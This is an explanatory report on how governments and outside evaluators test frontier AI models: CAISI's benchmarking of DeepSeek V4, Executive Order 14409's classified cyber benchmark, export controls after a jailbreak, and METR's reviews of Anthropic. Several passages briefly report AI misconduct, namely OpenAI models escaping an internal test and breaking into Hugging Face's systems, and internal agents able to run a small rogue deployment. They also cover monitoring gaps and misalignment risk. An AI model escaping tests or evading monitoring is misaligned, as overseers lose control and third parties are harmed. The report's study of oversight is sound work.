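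The AI Security Institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to develop good practice with the companies, and this could later become formal standards. The paper also warns that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. A test shortly before release, even a compulsory one, would come too late for those risks.

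## Testing of frontier models by the United States government

In September 2026 the White House asked for American agencies to test new models before Britain's institute did. At the time, America's testing centre had no permanent director and about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order had given the NSA, rather than the centre, the job of deciding which models the government should see early.

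### One centre with three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in a headline on its *AI Safety Institute* page. President Trump later ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

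The centre continued much of its earlier work under a new name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it kept testing models after 2025, although people had expected it to switch from safety to speeding up AI. Like the British institute, it needs the companies' consent to test their models. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

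In May 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, staff had to remove the announcement from NIST's website days later without learning why.

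Outsiders have seen only a handful of those evaluations. In 2024 the centre and the British institute published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After the centre was renamed, it mostly published evaluations of Chinese models.

### A Chinese model on nine benchmarks

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek reported that the model performed roughly as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

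The staff ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, using the settings that DeepSeek recommended. They reproduced DeepSeek's score on one set of science questions to check that they had set the model up properly. They had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of the nine benchmarks. One was a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation withholds from the public. The other was PortBench, the centre's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language.

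| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solves mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewrites programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |
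| ARC-AGI-2 (kept back) | Solves abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two tests that DeepSeek could not easily have seen, and by 14 on hacking. Of the other six tests, it scored higher on four and was at most five points behind on the other two. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material similar to the public questions, perhaps unintentionally. It may also be that V4 is worse at unfamiliar puzzles and long practical tasks. Several of the public tests are so easy for these models that their scores cluster near 100 per cent, which hides differences in ability.

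To combine the results, the centre treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

The centre estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the scores, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

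The eight-month figure depends a good deal on the choice of tests. Each of the five fields counted equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so two of V4's weakest results made up two-fifths of the total. The centre also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

The centre's finding that Chinese models lag behind suits an administration that wants America to lead. But the centre also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, which the administration probably did not welcome. The centre published its scores and settings, and anyone with enough computing power can download V4 and repeat the public tests. Outsiders cannot check an evaluation of an unreleased American model this way.

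### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the centre a formal mandate, but he cancelled the signing at the last minute on 21 May 2026. He said he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The order he signed on 2 June does not mention the centre.

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House advisers and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in this work, through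 the director of NIST.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company finishing a model that it thinks is good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also help choose those partners, which might include electricity companies that want to find and fix weaknesses in their networks before criminals can use the model. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports often count from.

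The company can also decline to do any of this. The order says nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The classified process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Large developers might refuse to take part, 30 days might not be long enough to find the dangers, and the order provides no new money. Storing sensitive details of models on government computers could also attract hackers.

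### Export controls ten days later

The government soon showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing rule. In a letter to the administration on 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to switch off both models for everyone.

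The department cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. People later described it as a narrow jailbreak. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

A company that knows this has a strong reason to volunteer its next model, whatever the order says about licensing, but it cannot easily tell what would satisfy the government. The senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, whether a company can submit technical evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking.

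The testing centre exists to do work such as judging how much a jailbreak matters. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre was only peripherally involved in the decisions about Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, and attributes the export controls to a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. In Transformer's view, the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

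### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

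Later that month Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that outside researchers and companies build on it. Budd also praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work with the centre.

The halt was partial. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leading American models managed a full exploit, in which the attacker runs code of its choice on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 managed none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it access.

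In August Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had directed the centre to study both and publish the results where appropriate. If the centre did stop, fear of helping attackers does not fully explain why, because it had published findings about hacking, and hackers could not use the findings on censorship and propaganda.

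### A framework that companies had to memorise

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there were no plans to release it. Companies saw the final version at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory.

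Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, which partly addresses the worry about hackers. The framework leaves out open models, even though a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it.

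Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then see nearly the same product as the public but miss dangers that arise earlier. In July, for example, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents, according to Axios.

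Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The secrecy is hard to justify because describing who may ask for a review and how the government protects a company's model would give attackers little help. Developers outside the meetings need that information to know whether the framework applies to them.

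### Who the testers answer to

The centre has lacked a permanent head since Chris Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

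On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had begun informally. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year in funding. Spending $250,000 a year on each of 40 employees would leave nothing for computing.

Some people think closeness to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support this view. The centre's formal separation from the White House did little to help it when the White House was deciding what to do about Fable and Mythos. Testers who work beside the decision-makers can at least tell them that a jailbreak is minor before a product is shut down.

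Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Collin Burns's removal, reportedly over his work for Anthropic, suggests that they might also interfere to hurt a company they dislike. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, because outsiders do not know who can change a report. Publication would make it much easier to detect. If the White House had pressed the centre to exaggerate DeepSeek's weaknesses, for example, other researchers could have rerun the public tests and found different scores.

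### The case for a secret benchmark

The NSA knows more about hacking than the testing centre could learn on $10 million a year. It breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-protected target. Much of that knowledge is secret, so the agency could not use it in a public test.

Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, and V4's scores suggest how misleading familiar questions can be. If a hacking benchmark contained unrepaired weaknesses in real software, publishing it could help attackers exploit them. Hiding the threshold might also stop a company from adjusting a model to score just below it, though under a voluntary framework a company can avoid review by declining it.

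These are strong reasons to hide the test questions but weaker ones to hide everything else. The centre kept PortBench's tasks private but published descriptions of them and each model's scores. The NSA could do something similar once a model is on sale, because criminals can then test its hacking ability themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders have no chance to catch its mistakes. Even good testers make mistakes, such as the set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in Britain's Zero Energy test. That error is known because the results were public, but a similar one in the classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years.

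The NSA's interests matter too. NIST once relied on the NSA for a random-number generator that very probably contained a back door. The NSA has less reason to mislead anyone about AI models, since it gains nothing obvious by calling a dangerous one safe. But it could exploit the security holes that a model finds before anyone fixes them, as it could with unpublished attacks on ciphers. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate repairs, but it does not require the NSA to share everything it finds.

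### Assessment by federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a second assessor. The Defense Department would choose one or more federally funded research and development centres, outside organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, to assess the models. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud-computing services for the government.

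These research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI developers for money. Unlike the Skipjack panel, a permanent team would have time to rerun the NSA's tests and write many of its own. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money, and time would be tight if the assessors had to finish within the 30 days.

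Their independence from the government is less certain. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which is on the federation's list, works mainly for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would let companies see whether they qualify without revealing the tests.

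The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, whose tasks would include measuring and evaluating AI models. Its staff would not depend on the NSA's parent department for their budget, so they could more easily tell the NSA that it was wrong. To do so, they would need access to the classified benchmark, and the order lets the agencies that run the benchmark decide who gets access.

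## Outside evaluators and the European AI Office

The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use would still work for the government. Some evaluators belong to neither the state nor a developer, and Britain and the European Union already give money to one of them, METR. A government could buy the expertise it lacks from such a group, but it would still have to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

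### METR's money, staff and access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times what the American testing centre receives in a year. Its website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders.

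METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models. METR could probably pay for that, but only the companies can supply their unreleased models and internal data.

AI companies now share much more with outside evaluators than they used to. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that work should not be called an audit. By spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all letting METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden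 a large one from an active investigation.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six people received company computers, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic had more control over what METR could publish from its two main reviews of the company that autumn.

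### The October review

Anthropic regularly assesses the dangers of its own models. In one chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It made eight claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knew about.

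In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but they disagreed about why it was low. They thought the main reason was the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

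That makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If good training made a model safe, similar training might make its successor safe too. But if the model was safe because it could not do much harm, their agreement offers no reassurance about a more capable one.

Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after its comments but none of their conclusions. However, Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers who have only the public version cannot tell how much weaker.

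A veto can also make published reviews harder to trust even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell whether it blocked harsher ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic blocked a harsher review, but under those terms readers could not have ruled it out.

### The November assessment

METR also spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, new dangers could arrive sooner than governments expect.

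METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's time, whereas JPMorgan had around 65 resident examiners. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the company's use of AI. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

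METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

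Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, AI would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points.

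Anthropic had sounded more cautious in its own August report, telling the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The estimate is too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

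The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The filing therefore does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

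METR had already challenged Anthropic on the same subject in May. METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### What readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

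Anyone can check the scores of released models, but those scores don't clearly show that progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but readers have to trust METR and Anthropic for those scores.

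METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A government planning ahead might care about this finding even more than about the current speed, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have disagreed with METR, so a second opinion would be valuable.

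METR is in a better position than the five experts who reviewed Skipjack in one respect, because it could see and describe recent results that outsiders can partly compare with public data. But readers still rely largely on its judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to improve the methods.

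Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a regulator that does not build models. The British parliamentary committee that Anthropic turned down had no evaluator of its own inside the company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

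The two autumn reviews answer part of this criticism, which Gyges published in September. METR called Anthropic's case inadequate and questioned a figure the company had given the public. But METR still cannot force Anthropic to grant it access or act on its findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and even they were sometimes too deferential to the banks.

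### Depending on people inside

Evaluators also need a company's employees to tell them where to look. METR reports that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They had deep access to the monitoring system and found gaps in it, and OpenAI then widened its monitoring.

On 9 October 2026, shortly before METR published those findings, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.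 He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what they had permission to disclose. The researchers could have broken a legitimate rule while telling METR something useful. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

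Even if the dismissals were justified, an employee who is unsure of the rules may answer an evaluator's question correctly but leave out a related problem that the evaluator didn't know to ask about. At Boeing, a designee worried about repeated MCAS activation but never told the FAA. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would legal protection for those who follow them.

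### Licensed private certifiers

At present, developers mostly choose who evaluates them and on what terms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license and oversee private bodies, which would evaluate developers and certify those that met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to rob a bank, the bank might be unable to sue the developer.

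The certifiers would look at the whole company, including its research practices and internal models. Ball prefers this to licensing individual models because developers update them almost weekly, and a rule written for today's most advanced models soon covers models much weaker than the newest ones.

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. These bodies could also become more expert than a government agency, since they could hire faster and pay more. METR's fundraising suggests money is available for this work, though METR gets it from donors and so would not have to please the companies it certified.

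One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating analysts gave more favorable ratings to companies they later joined, and a certifier might depend on the goodwill of three or four clients for all its business. Competition could make the problem worse, because a developer that disliked one certifier's questions could hire another.

Ball answers that the government would oversee the certifiers, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. If the government withdrew a lenient certifier's authority, companies that had relied on its certificates could lose their protection from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations.

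This arrangement works only if officials can recognise a lenient certifier before a disaster reveals the leniency. They may also hesitate to punish a certifier if that would suddenly expose a large developer to lawsuits. And a careless developer that doesn't fear lawsuits can choose not to seek certification.

Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator might help more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with private auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the old system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

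A government could assign AI evaluators in the same way. Repeating their evaluations would be harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, though, because a second team may disagree with the first about what counts as a dangerous model.

### Europe's powers and contractors

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. The Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules on these models under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. The Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union.

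To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

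The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The independence rule excludes many of the people who have built frontier models most recently, because they work for the developers.

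The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of the Office's units concentrates on AI safety. That year the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with safety, split into six parts, including one on cyberattacks and one on loss of control. METR has a contract to help the Office with its methods for assessing loss of control.

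Developers choose some of the evaluators under the European system too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose serious risks, with some exceptions. The Office can order its own evaluation if it disagrees with the company's, but it first has to notice what is wrong with the company's evaluation.

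There was no public case of the Office using its new powers in the first four months, but it may have used them privately. It can request information without announcing it, and the Act protects companies' trade secrets. Until the Office publishes a contested evaluation, outsiders cannot judge how well it uses contractors or how firmly it questions them.

The Office's powers could solve a problem that METR had at Anthropic. The Office could demand some of the evidence that a company withholds from the public, if it needs it to check compliance, and show it to independent experts. The company could still ask the Office to keep the evidence confidential, so the public would have to trust the Office instead of the company. An American ban on sharing a model abroad would be as much of an obstacle in the EU as in Britain.

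### What a buyer still has to know

Suppose METR tells the Office that a developer is improving its models twice as fast as before. An official who doesn't know how to train a model can still ask which tasks the figure covers, why adding other developers' models reduces it to 1.4, and what evidence METR was unable to see. But the official needs enough interactional expertise to understand the answers and notice when one is missing. NIST approved Dual_EC despite a missing answer from the NSA.

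A government that buys evaluations also has to decide which dangers they should cover. METR concentrates on loss of control, so a government that bought only its evaluations might learn little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The choice of dangers is partly political, so a contractor should not make it alone.

Buying from one supplier also creates a risk of shared mistakes. METR receives funding from Britain's institute, gives the European AI Office paid advice, and reviews risk reports that Anthropic publishes. If the institute, the Office and Anthropic all reached the same conclusion, they might look like independent sources while relying on the same methods. The Office could ask two groups to assess a model without seeing each other's work, and have its own staff repeat the most important tests. Those staff would need some contributory expertise in testing,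 though not in building models.

At €300,000 a year for each expert, an effort the size of METR's November assessment would cost about €160,000 in salaries. Finding a second team might be harder than paying for one, because very few groups outside the AI companies have experience with this work.
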